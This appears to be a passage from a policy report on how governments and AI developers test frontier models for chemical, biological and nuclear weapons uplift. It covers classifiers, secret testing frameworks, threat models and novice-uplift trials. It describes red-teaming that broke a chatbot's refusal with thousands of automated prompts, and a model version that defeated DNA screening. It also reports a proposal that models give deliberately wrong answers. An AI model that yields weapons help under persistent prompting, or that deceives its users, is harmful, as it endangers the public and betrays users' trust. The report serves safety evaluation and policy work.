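The weapons knowledge comes largely from the TRAINS taskforce. The Energy Department's version of NIST's announcement lists ten founding national laboratories, including Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. These three design and engineer the US nuclear arsenal. NIST assigns the taskforce's members to develop new tests, assess risks jointly and red team models together. Since the nuclear specialists already work for the government, they can compare a model's answers with classified knowledge without sending that knowledge to a company.

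Government testers still need help with the model. In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a former federal official said that earlier government testing had involved "a lot of hand holding" from companies, which explained what they expected their models to do. Testers who depend on such explanations may miss an ability that the company has also missed. The official thought agencies were now ready to examine models on their own.

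The agreements may also leave out some of the most capable systems. Companies often use a new model internally for some time before releasing it, or never release it at all. In *After Mythos*, a set of proposals from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Covino say the existing agreements appear to cover only models intended for release. They want CAISI to negotiate access to internal models, and would raise its budget from $10 million to at least $84 million a year.

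Britain's AI Security Institute has more money and a broader mix of people. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a spring 2026 New York Times report carried by The Star, describes a staff of about 100 that includes weapons inspectors, public health researchers and codebreakers. The reporters watched four staff members try to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused at first, but it eventually produced detailed instructions after the team used a program to send it thousands of prompts.

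This showed that the safeguards had failed, but not that the instructions would have worked. The institute is better placed to judge that because it employs weapons specialists as well as computer scientists. It says it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including some that let it obtain instructions for chemical and biological weapons. It tells the companies about the gaps, and they try to fix them and report back.

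The institute publishes some of its research but shares much of it only with certain agencies and companies. It has no power to regulate, and the companies do not tell it how they trained their models. Its access depends on the companies' goodwill and, increasingly, on the US government's. In April 2026, it was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos. By September, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the institute until US agencies had tested them, according to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting. Anthropic did not give it Claude Mythos 5.1, though the institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. If even the closest US ally can lose early access, experts from other countries can hardly count on it.

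### A worked case: the nuclear classifier

Anthropic built a filter for nuclear questions with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the US nuclear arsenal. The filter is the most fully documented attempt to turn classified weapons knowledge into something a company can use.

In April 2024, NNSA specialists started red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether it would share dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic told Axios that it believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment (*Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, 2024). After about a year of testing, NNSA and Anthropic began working on a safeguard.

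The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation might be about developing a nuclear weapon rather than about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. Anthropic could use the indicators to identify worrying conversations without learning the answers to any secret questions.

Anthropic then built a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, much as a spam filter sorts email. The NNSA could not share all it knew, and Anthropic did not want to hand over its customers' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts. Anthropic generated these from NNSA examples, some worrying and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA checked the labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new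 tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300.

In the preliminary test that Anthropic published in August 2025, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. If all the errors were missed harmful prompts, about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful. Out of 300 prompts, that would be about 220 harmful ones, of which the classifier missed about 11, and only about 80 harmless ones.

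Making no mistakes on 80 harmless prompts is a good result, but the true error rate could still be nearly 4%. Even a much lower rate would matter, because very few people who ask about nuclear physics want to build a bomb. If 100 out of 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects are worrying, a classifier that catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag about 1,000 harmless conversations, more than ten for every worrying one it catches.

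When Anthropic tried the classifier on a portion of Claude's real traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons that only concerned recent events in the Middle East. A second tool, which summarizes groups of flagged conversations, identified them as harmless. The classifier also flagged deliberately worrying prompts from some of Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. That is encouraging, but professional testers' prompts may be more obvious than those of someone trying to hide a weapons program. Anthropic has not published a detection rate for real traffic, and could not easily measure one because nobody knows how many dangerous conversations the classifier missed.

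Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, doubts that the exercise protects anyone. The institute's summary of her objection describes Anthropic's promise as both a magic trick and "security theater." She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to block.

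Khlaaf's premise is plausible, since nobody would deliberately train a commercial chatbot on warhead designs. But building a weapon also takes a great deal of ordinary physics and engineering, and Morland's article showed how far a patient person could get with public sources. A filter that stops a chatbot from teaching this material to someone trying to build a weapon might be useful even if the chatbot knows no secrets. How useful depends on how well Claude could teach it without the filter. The NNSA's specialists spent a year investigating this, but Anthropic's account omits their findings, so outsiders can't tell whether the danger the classifier is meant to block is real.

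The case is still a useful example for a forum, because it shows that experts can improve a company's safeguards without revealing what they know. Anthropic planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could copy it. But a classifier sorts conversations by subject and apparent purpose. It does not measure uplift, so the company still doesn't know whether its next model will remove a bottleneck that its last model did not.

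### Hersman's AI Threat Fusion Center

The classifier came out of a partnership between one company and one agency. In July 2026, Rebecca Hersman, a researcher at the think tank GovAI and former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposed a permanent channel for such work, which she calls an AI Threat Fusion Center. It would combine classified intelligence with what companies see inside their models, and cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks that no other body handles.

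Hersman's argument starts from the Mythos episode, in which the government forced Anthropic to take its newest models offline for more than two weeks in June. She calls it a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they went along. She thinks improvising worked partly because cyberattacks are common and well understood. A response to a biological threat would be harder to improvise, since there are few real attacks to learn from and no established channel for sharing information about them.

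The center would have a small core of people with clearances, from government and companies. Others could get a one-time briefing, which gives a person access to one particular secret and nothing else. For everyone else, the center would write sanitized versions of its findings. Intelligence agencies call such a version a "tear line," after the line on a secret report below which the text is safe to pass on. The NNSA's list of risk indicators was much the same kind of product. Hersman also wants the center to lower the classification of material on a fixed timetable, so that findings do not stay classified out of habit.

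The forum would have its own secure rooms and classified computers, and would test frontier models itself. Companies would report suspicious patterns of use, high-risk prompts and answers, and new capabilities, but not identifiable user records or trade secrets. In return, they would get intelligence about real threats, which they could use to design better tests and filters. For example, someone who knows that a hostile group is stuck at one stage of a weapons project can check whether a model helps with that stage.

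Companies may fear what the government will do with their reports, so Hersman proposes firewalls to stop agencies from using shared data for punitive regulation or law enforcement, and legal protection for companies that share in good faith. The center would collect no foreign intelligence and have no police role, and companies would help run it. The firewalls are probably the hardest part of the proposal to make credible. If the center learned that a model gave substantial help with a biological weapon, and the company did nothing, officials would face enormous pressure to use the information anyway. A promise in a founding document would not reassure a company much after the events of June. A law might, but Hersman would rather start with imperfect arrangements than wait for Congress.

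She would begin with biology, where she sees relative agreement that serious AI risks are coming. She cites a 2025 test on which a leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, but notes that the test measured knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. Biology also seems legally easier to start with, because much of the relevant science is public and a center could discuss it without handling Restricted Data.

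Like a standing forum, the planned center would have permanent staff and fixed procedures, and companies would share control of it. But its membership would be narrow. Hersman thinks a fully joint international body would take too long to negotiate, so the center would work with the British institute and other allies through a looser network. Independent scientists would mostly see material below the tear line.

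Rosen and Covino had earlier proposed a related arrangement in which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence would collect secret threat information, CAISI would handle reports from industry, and the government would keep a reserve of cleared outside experts to call on in a crisis. The reserve would partly solve the problem of slow clearances, because the background investigations would be finished before the experts were needed.

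In fall 2026 President Trump took a step in a similar direction by creating a "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, the force has 120 days to recommend a federal response to advanced AI, and its subjects include biosecurity and how companies report breaches. The force is temporary but could recommend a permanent center.

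### Secret rules and unpublished findings

Hersman's proposal assumes that some secrecy is necessary. The US government's recent conduct shows how secrecy can extend from weapons knowledge to testing rules and test results.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, requires agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rules out any mandatory license. An earlier draft would have allowed 90 days of access, but Trump postponed signing it, saying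 he disliked parts of it and worried about competition with China.

The order's benchmarks measure only cyber abilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at virology could fall below the threshold, and nothing in the order would bring it to a biologist's attention.

The order also required agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. They finished it around August 1, but the White House decided not to publish it. On August 4, officials went over it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. People briefed on the meetings told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the government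 would keep models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and log their access.

A second Axios story, *Scoop* (September 9, 2026), reports that officials did not let the companies scan or photograph the final text, so company staff are relying on memory. One source summarized the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies, "you know what I mean." Firms that were not at the meeting know even less, and Semafor found concern in the industry that they may not volunteer for the review as a result.

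The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework in September. The government replied on October 30 that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The framework is seven pages long. Most of the other records are messages to AI companies about which trusted partners may use a model early. The government is withholding the framework partly under an exemption for classified national security information, even though officials showed the document to company staff in August.

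In June, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the order into effect, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times and based on unnamed sources. Officials also told the center to take down its announcement of the May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI kept testing models internally. As of November, after the deadline for the framework had passed, it had still not resumed publishing. La Nación reports that members of Congress began asking in August why it had stopped.

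There are reasons to keep parts of this work secret. A developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to do well or badly on them, and a foreign government could learn from them which kind of help US agencies consider most useful. Semafor's *View* adds that early knowledge of a model's hacking abilities could be strategically valuable to the government, which would want to keep it private anyway. The same article suggests that the White House may have little to hide yet, because the science of testing models is still immature.

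These reasons apply much less to the definition of a covered model or how to submit one. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export control rules have long contained public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government's assessment methods stayed secret. A company could work out whether the rule applied to it without seeing any classified test. A public threshold for biological and nuclear abilities would have to be vaguer, since naming the exact bottleneck that worries the experts would itself be an information hazard. Developers could still use a vaguer threshold to decide when to contact the government.

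Secret tests also need someone to check them. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a proposal to give the testing to independent, government-funded research centers such as MITRE or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, whose staff already do classified work. The NSA helps to set the classified standard and then decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the responsible agencies can catch a mistake, and developers can't see whether officials treat rival companies alike. Under the proposal, the centers would report whether a model exceeded each threshold, fell short of it or gave an inconclusive result, and the NSA would keep the final decision. The suggested budget is $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that.

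This seems a sensible compromise that a forum could copy for weapons tests, because Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia have the same legal status as the centers in the proposal. Outside scientists still wouldn't see the tests, but they would have some assurance that someone besides the people who wrote them had checked them.

### The physicists who withheld their papers

Scientists have managed secrecy about weapons on their own, at least for a short time. After the discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938, the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing work that might help Germany build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway in spring 1939, and the effort collapsed. Szilard could not enforce his informal request, and physicists who kept quiet risked losing credit to those who published.

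In 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, helped set up a National Research Council committee that solved part of this problem. Journal editors sent it papers that touched on fission, and physicists on the committee advised whether to hold them back. Compliance was voluntary. An author whose paper was held back could keep its original submission date and so still claim the discovery later. For example, the Princeton physicist Louis Turner submitted a paper in May 1940 that pointed toward the use of plutonium, and it appeared in 1946.

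Fission research was not yet secret by law, so the committee's members could read everything they judged and discuss it with the author, an advantage that a forum on AI would lack. They also kept the dangerous content secret without hiding the procedure from the people who had to follow it, which is roughly the reverse of the White House's approach to developers. But an author lost little when a paper was held back, as long as its submission date was preserved, while a company can lose a great deal of money by holding back a model. New models also don't all have to pass through a small group of people, as papers did with journal editors.

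In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program. A forum that published its findings on most models but withheld them for one would give rivals a similar clue. It could avoid this by publishing the same short notice for every model it tests, whatever the result.

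## Judging whether a capability creates a concrete risk

A test score measures what a model can do, but a developer deciding whether to release the model needs to know how much more likely it makes an attack, if at all. People who accept the same scores often give very different answers, usually because they disagree about which part of making a weapon is hard. Writing down a threat model at least helps them find where they disagree.

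### A threat model as a chain

An attacker has to get through several stages, and failure at any of them ends the attempt. A simple threat model therefore multiplies:

*expected successful attacks = number of attempts × the product of the chances of passing each stage*

A hypothetical attack has four stages: obtaining the materials, producing the agent, turning it into a usable weapon, and delivering it. With made-up chances of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5 of passing each stage, the chance of passing all four is 0.005, or one in 200. If 20 groups each try once over a decade, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.1, which means roughly a one-in-ten chance that at least one succeeds.

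If a new model raises the chance of successful production from 0.2 to 0.6, the product of the chances becomes 0.015, three times what it was. If the model instead raises the chance of obtaining the materials from 0.5 to 0.6, the product is only 0.006, a fifth more than before. The product grows by the same factor as the chance that changed. Since no chance can exceed 1, even perfect help with a stage that half of all attempts already pass can only double the product.

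| Stage (fictional numbers) | Chance of passing | Share of all attempts still going afterward | Most that help at this stage could multiply the total by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the materials | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Producing the agent | 0.2 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Making a usable weapon | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Delivering it | 0.5 | 0.005 | 2 |

A developer can measure how much a model helps at one stage by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. But the developer usually can't tell which stage of a real weapons effort its test resembles, or how often people failed at that stage without the model. Weapons experts have to supply both, and an error in the failure rate can greatly change the estimated risk. If the chance of producing the agent without the model was 0.02 and not 0.2, help at that stage could multiply the overall chance of success by as much as 50, rather than 5.

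Each chance also applies only to groups that have passed the earlier stages. These groups tend to be more capable than those that dropped out, so weaker groups that a model helps through one stage may fail at the next. In 1,000 attempts with the numbers above, 100 groups produce the agent without the model, ten turn it into a weapon and five deliver it. With the model, 300 groups produce the agent. If the 200 extra groups have only a 1 in 50 chance of making a usable weapon, they add four weapons to the original ten, and seven of the 14 are delivered. The risk has risen by 40%, but a developer who tested only production would have reported that it had tripled.

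A developer can also make the opposite mistake and overlook an increase in risk. If a model makes each of the four stages 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the overall chance of success nearly quadruples, but no single test would look alarming. Some of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed worried about this gradual build-up.

AI may also change the number of attempts, and doubling the attempts doubles the result. Transformer notes that nearly 10,000 people a year earn doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences in the United States, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, are still the deadliest in modern US history. Apparently very few people who have the skill want to use it this way. In *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, Klempner (2026) argues that people who do want to kill on a large scale have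 been held back more by a lack of ability than by a lack of motive. Both observations can be true, but the two groups need separate chains, because a trained biologist might have good chances at most stages but almost never try, while an extremist might be willing to try but have almost no chance of succeeding.

AI could raise the extremist's chances at each stage. It could also persuade people to try who would otherwise have thought an attack hopeless, though they would probably be less capable than those already trying. The number of people who would attempt an attack has to come from intelligence agencies and police, because virologists have no special knowledge of it. This is one reason a forum needs security experts as well as scientists.

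The chain estimates the number of attacks but not how bad each one is. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes the danger that AI lowers the barriers for more people from the danger that it raises the "ceiling of harm" by helping skilled people build something worse. To include the second danger, a forum would multiply the expected number of attacks by the expected harm from each. By this measure, a model that is useless to beginners could still be very dangerous if a government laboratory used it.

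Nobody knows the true values for any real weapon, so a forum would have to pool its experts' rough estimates. The chain can still help it decide what to investigate. If two experts agree on every stage but one, their next experiment should examine that stage.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known test of models' knowledge of dangerous biology is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and its collaborators released in 2025. Its questions cover practical problems in virology laboratories, such as why an experiment has failed. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) explains that each question comes with four to ten statements, and a test taker scores only by picking every true statement and no false ones. A blind guess has a 1 in 16 chance of being right when there are four statements and about a 1 in 1,000 chance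 when there are ten.

The virologists who took the test had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look up anything, but they couldn't ask a colleague or an AI model. They averaged about 22%. OpenAI's o3, the leading model at the time, scored 44%. It beat 94% of the virologists even on questions in their own specialties, which is the figure Hersman cited.

Scores have kept rising since. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, an online tracker, lists 48% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% in June 2026, better than every human expert. The model did this without Codex, the software that lets it work as an agent. Different testers may run a test in slightly different ways, so a gap of a few points means little, but models have clearly been ahead of the experts for more than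 a year.

The research group Epoch AI found that models had quickly reached near-perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of dangerous biology, but not on the Virology Capabilities Test. A test can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one once both score near-perfectly, so this one has stayed useful for longer than most. Several developers also use it, having shared it through the Frontier Model Forum, so it comes closer than most tests to a common measure for the industry.

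But nobody can put the 54% score into the chain, because it isn't the chance of passing any stage. A model that scores two and a half times as well as an expert doesn't make an attack two and a half times as likely. To get from the score to the risk, a weapons expert would have to estimate how often a real attempt fails because nobody involved could answer this kind of question. The expert would also have to judge whether the people involved would know what to ask, recognize a wrong answer, and have the manual skill to act on a right one. Experts wrote the test questions in technical language, while a beginner might notice only that the liquid had gone cloudy.

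This also makes further score increases hard to interpret. An untrained person who could not make use of a model that scored 44% will probably not get much more out of one that scores 54%. The difference could matter more to a trained microbiologist working outside their specialty.

### Two trials with beginners

Two studies published in February 2026 gave people with little or no experience in biology access to models. One found no clear benefit, and the other found a large one.

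*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in a real laboratory. (LLMs, or large language models, are the technology behind chatbots.) In summer 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people from around Boston, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to complete five tasks. Together, the tasks resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus.

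Seventy-seven randomly chosen participants could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Staff told everyone what to produce, but participants had to work out the method themselves and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The graders didn't know which group had made each sample.

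Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, which makes it weak evidence that models do not help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they calculate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which at such low rates is nearly the same as a doubling of the chance. A forum would want to know about an effect of that size, because doubling the chance of passing one stage doubles the chance of completing the whole chain.

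The trial's other results suggest a modest benefit. About 69% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps into which the researchers divided the work. Combining the evidence from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a lower chance of success with AI) to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it uses far more of the data.

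The participants' behavior helps explain why the benefit was small. The models often got genetic sequences and materials wrong, and beginners could not easily notice the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Four in ten AI users never uploaded a photo to ask what had gone wrong. Over the eight weeks, the AI users lost confidence in the models' help, while people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

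The trial covered only some of the steps needed to make a weapon. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory with the materials in stock, so the trial didn't test whether AI helps someone obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Participants also didn't have to combine the tasks into one continuous project, and none of the tasks resembled turning an agent into a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the study and had a seat on its advisory board, which approved publication, but the funders had no authority over the design.

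Zhang and colleagues, who mostly worked at Scale AI and SecureBio, ran their study entirely on computers. They gave 57 beginners problems from eight sets of difficult biology questions and design tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants could consult several leading models, while others had only the internet. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high.

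On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners scored 5% with the internet and 28% with AI, while experts scored 22%. Beginners with AI also beat the experts on a test about human pathogens, but not on one about molecular biology. These comparisons slightly overstate the beginners' ability, because they had AI and plenty of time, while the experts had no AI and at most half an hour per question.

Both results can be right, because the studies measured different things. Zhang and colleagues' participants succeeded by giving a correct answer, and Hong and colleagues' participants by handing in a sample that passed a laboratory check. AI may help beginners answer questions without making them much better at laboratory work. The internet group in the laboratory study also had eight weeks to find videos and instructions, so information may not have been the main obstacle for many of them. The computer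 study used difficult questions that beginners could rarely answer by searching, which left a lot of room for AI to help.

One of Zhang and colleagues' own results supports this explanation. In a long virology design task, the researchers gave every participant the scientific paper containing most of what they needed. The AI group scored 53% and the internet group 58%, a gap too small to show which group did better. The models seem to have added little once people had the right document. This result is only suggestive, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

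The results may also be closer than they seem. Hong and colleagues' trial does not show that AI has no effect, because their range of plausible effects goes up to 2.6 and AI could still be a considerable help in the laboratory. Nor is Zhang and colleagues' study enough to conclude that beginners can now do an expert's job.

In both studies, people did not get the full benefit of the models' abilities. On the molecular biology test, for example, beginners with AI scored 25%, but models working alone scored 49%. Some of this gap might disappear if people had more practice or if the model did more of the work itself.

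Zhang and colleagues also report that about 90% of the AI group showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. They suggest that plausible but wrong answers would deter misuse better than refusals, because people who are refused know to look elsewhere. That may be true of attackers, but a doctor or vaccine researcher who triggered the safeguard by accident would get a wrong answer too, without warning.

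Both trials used models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date. This is a general problem with evidence on uplift. At a 2025 roundtable described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), one participant said that the research then shaping policy had come out in 2024 and used models from 2022. Neither trial tested how much AI helps trained biologists, who start with better chances of success at several stages and may need help with only one.

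### Is unwritten skill the main barrier?

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programs at George Mason University, thinks most warnings about AI and biological weapons overrate information. Scientists rely heavily on *tacit knowledge*, skill that people acquire through practice and can't fully put into words. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she argues that tacit knowledge is harder to get than information, and that written instructions from a journal or a chatbot are of limited use without it.

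Her main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. Scientists at an institute in Russia designed it and sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff were professionals with government backing and what amounted to a complete recipe, but they could not produce the weapon until a team of the original designers came to work with them. Even then, adapting the process to the local equipment and conditions took another three years, for a total of five, and the result differed from the Russian original.

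Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that teams and organizations hold tacit knowledge, as individuals do. No member has all of a team's knowledge, so it tends to be lost when the team breaks up. An organization's knowledge lies partly in how it arranges its work. Secret programs are especially bad at building up such knowledge, because hiding from the authorities makes it harder for people to learn from each other.

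She also objects that assessments of new technology tend to look only at the first stage, designing or obtaining an agent, and ignore the stages that turn it into a weapon. In both the US and Soviet programs, agents were lost to contamination or failed partway through these stages. She wants analysts to ask which stage a technology makes easier, whether the effect reaches later stages, and what new expertise or complications it brings. Weapons experts have almost exactly this job in the chain.

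The Soviet case is strong evidence about factories that make weapons in quantity for an army. It is weaker evidence about a small group that would accept a crude weapon, because such a group might skip some of the stages that gave Stepnogorsk trouble. The factory staff also had no way to get an instant answer when something went wrong, and had to wait for the designers.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge and may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built a bomb. The case shows that a determined person can sometimes acquire practical skill alone. It doesn't show how often this happens, because people who tried and gave up rarely become case studies. Making an explosive also requires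 different skills from keeping a biological agent alive and uncontaminated.

Much of the disagreement is about how much unwritten skill a model could put into words when someone needs it. SecureBio calls the Virology Capabilities Test a test of tacit knowledge because its answers are things that virologists learn at the bench and seldom publish. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would call this definition too narrow. By her account, a multiple-choice question can cover only the part that people can explain, and they pass on the rest only by working side by side. She also argues that beginners can't tell good troubleshooting advice from bad.

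Hong and colleagues' trial supports each side on a different point. The models gave bad advice that beginners failed to catch, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would expect. But growing cells turned out to be one of the easier tasks, although the researchers had expected it to be difficult because it depends on tacit skills such as sterile technique. More than half of the internet group managed it without a teacher. So beginners can use videos and repeated attempts to learn at least some skills that experts consider tacit. An expert who learned a technique from a mentor may overestimate how necessary the mentor was, so a forum should be wary of relying on such memories where it could run a trial.

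### Agents, biological tools and automated laboratories

Most of the reassuring evidence concerns people who ask a chatbot for advice and then do the work themselves. An AI agent can do some of that work for them by writing code, running other software, looking at the results and trying again.

Many of the programs an AI agent could run were made for biologists. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 1,100 AI-enabled biological tools released since 2019, for purposes such as designing proteins and vaccines. Using these tools has generally required a specialist who knows which one to choose, how to prepare the data and how to read the output. The need for that expertise is a barrier to misuse that agents may be removing.

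Lee and colleagues tested seven leading models as agents. Many picked a suitable tool about 80% of the time when the question described what the tool should do, but all did worse when they had to work this out from a realistic scenario. The agents could also operate two specialized protein programs, but most did so inconsistently, often because they mishandled data. Adding biological detail to the instructions did not reliably help, which suggests that even a knowledgeable user would have trouble predicting when an agent will succeed. Models from the leading companies also refused many of the riskier requests, so the results reflect safeguards as well as ability.

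In SecureBio's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol rebuilt published biological AI tools using only the scientific papers that described them, and recovered 82% of the originals' performance on average. If agents can do this routinely, restricting access to a dangerous tool will do less to prevent misuse. The Frontier Model Forum warns of the same problem and adds that agents may be able to restore abilities that a tool's developers deliberately removed.

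A high score on a capability test can overstate the risk, as one of SecureBio's results shows. Companies that sell synthetic DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences, and SecureBio tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol could get around such screening. The version intended for release refused the task, but a version without trained refusals set a record on the test by reliably defeating one commercial screening program. It used a known method that SecureBio's biologists judged would be inconvenient for an attacker to carry out. A developer who saw only the score might well have raised the alarm. The biologists' judgment lowers the concern, though someone should check whether the method stays inconvenient as laboratory services improve.

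SecureBio's staff also found that the unrestricted version gave experts meaningful help with dual-use work, although a person still had to make up for its poor judgment. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the model as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a level that requires extra safeguards under the company's own thresholds. When SecureBio tested the safeguards after the limited release, the model refused 66% of high-risk requests, compared with over 90% for the best models. A refusal rate is not a stage in the chain, because a person can keep rephrasing a refused request.

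Automated laboratories could weaken the argument from tacit knowledge more directly. In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet and robots carry out the experiment, so customers don't need to be able to pipette accurately. An article from the University of Cambridge suggests that AI could erode the barrier of tacit knowledge as biotechnology becomes more automated and standardized. SecureBio already tests whether models can write code for laboratory robots. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) reports that researchers have also tested AI-written procedures in a real laboratory and confirmed that they work.

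Robots would replace only some of the skill that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes. Someone still has to notice when a result makes no sense and move the agent safely from one stage to the next. Cloud laboratories also add an obstacle, because they have staff, keep records and can turn customers away. They may make production easier for an attacker but make it harder to stay hidden, and a threat model that left out the chance of getting caught would count only the first effect.

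A much-discussed example of the Frontier Model Forum's worry about a higher ceiling of harm comes from Stanford University and the Arc Institute, where researchers used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary* reports that 16 of the 285 designs they tested worked, and that some of the new viruses reproduced faster than the natural virus they were based on.

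People disagree about how new these viruses are. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, a December essay by the blogger eukaryote (2026), compares the model to one trained on many copies of a famous poem that then reproduces it with a few changes. The comparison seems fair for most of what happened, because the researchers had trained the model further on thousands of the virus's close relatives. But one working design included a protein from a more distant relative, which human engineers had tried and failed to make work. A forum assessing a result like this would need virologists who can tell whether a design is new or a variation on known viruses. It would also need to take into account that trained scientists built and tested all 285 designs, so the experiment shows little about what anyone could do without such expertise.

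### Nuclear weapons and the Nth Country Experiment

The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large, expensive plants to produce and which states guard. Biological weapons have no ingredient that is equally scarce, although Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that living agents are difficult to work with because they are so sensitive to handling. A forum therefore can't assume that the same AI ability is equally dangerous in both fields. Good design advice might matter a great deal if most attempts fail at the design stage, but very little if they fail for lack of material.

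The US government ran something like an uplift test on this question in the 1960s. Officials worried about how many more countries might get the bomb, and called the next one the "Nth country." In spring 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only public sources. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn later left. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains declassified records, has published documents describing the experiment.

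The laboratory let the physicists communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression. The physicists had to avoid classified information, but they needed Q clearances because their own design would be Restricted Data.

The physicists finished their design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. Experts evaluated it in April 1967 as a "hypothetical test", without a real explosion. The physicists learned only after their final briefing at Livermore that the weapon would probably have worked, with a force on the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's.

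The experiment estimated the chance of passing the design stage of the chain with no secret information, and for this team the chance was high. If that is generally true, AI cannot multiply the risk by much at this stage, because most capable teams would pass it without AI. It might still save them a great deal of time.

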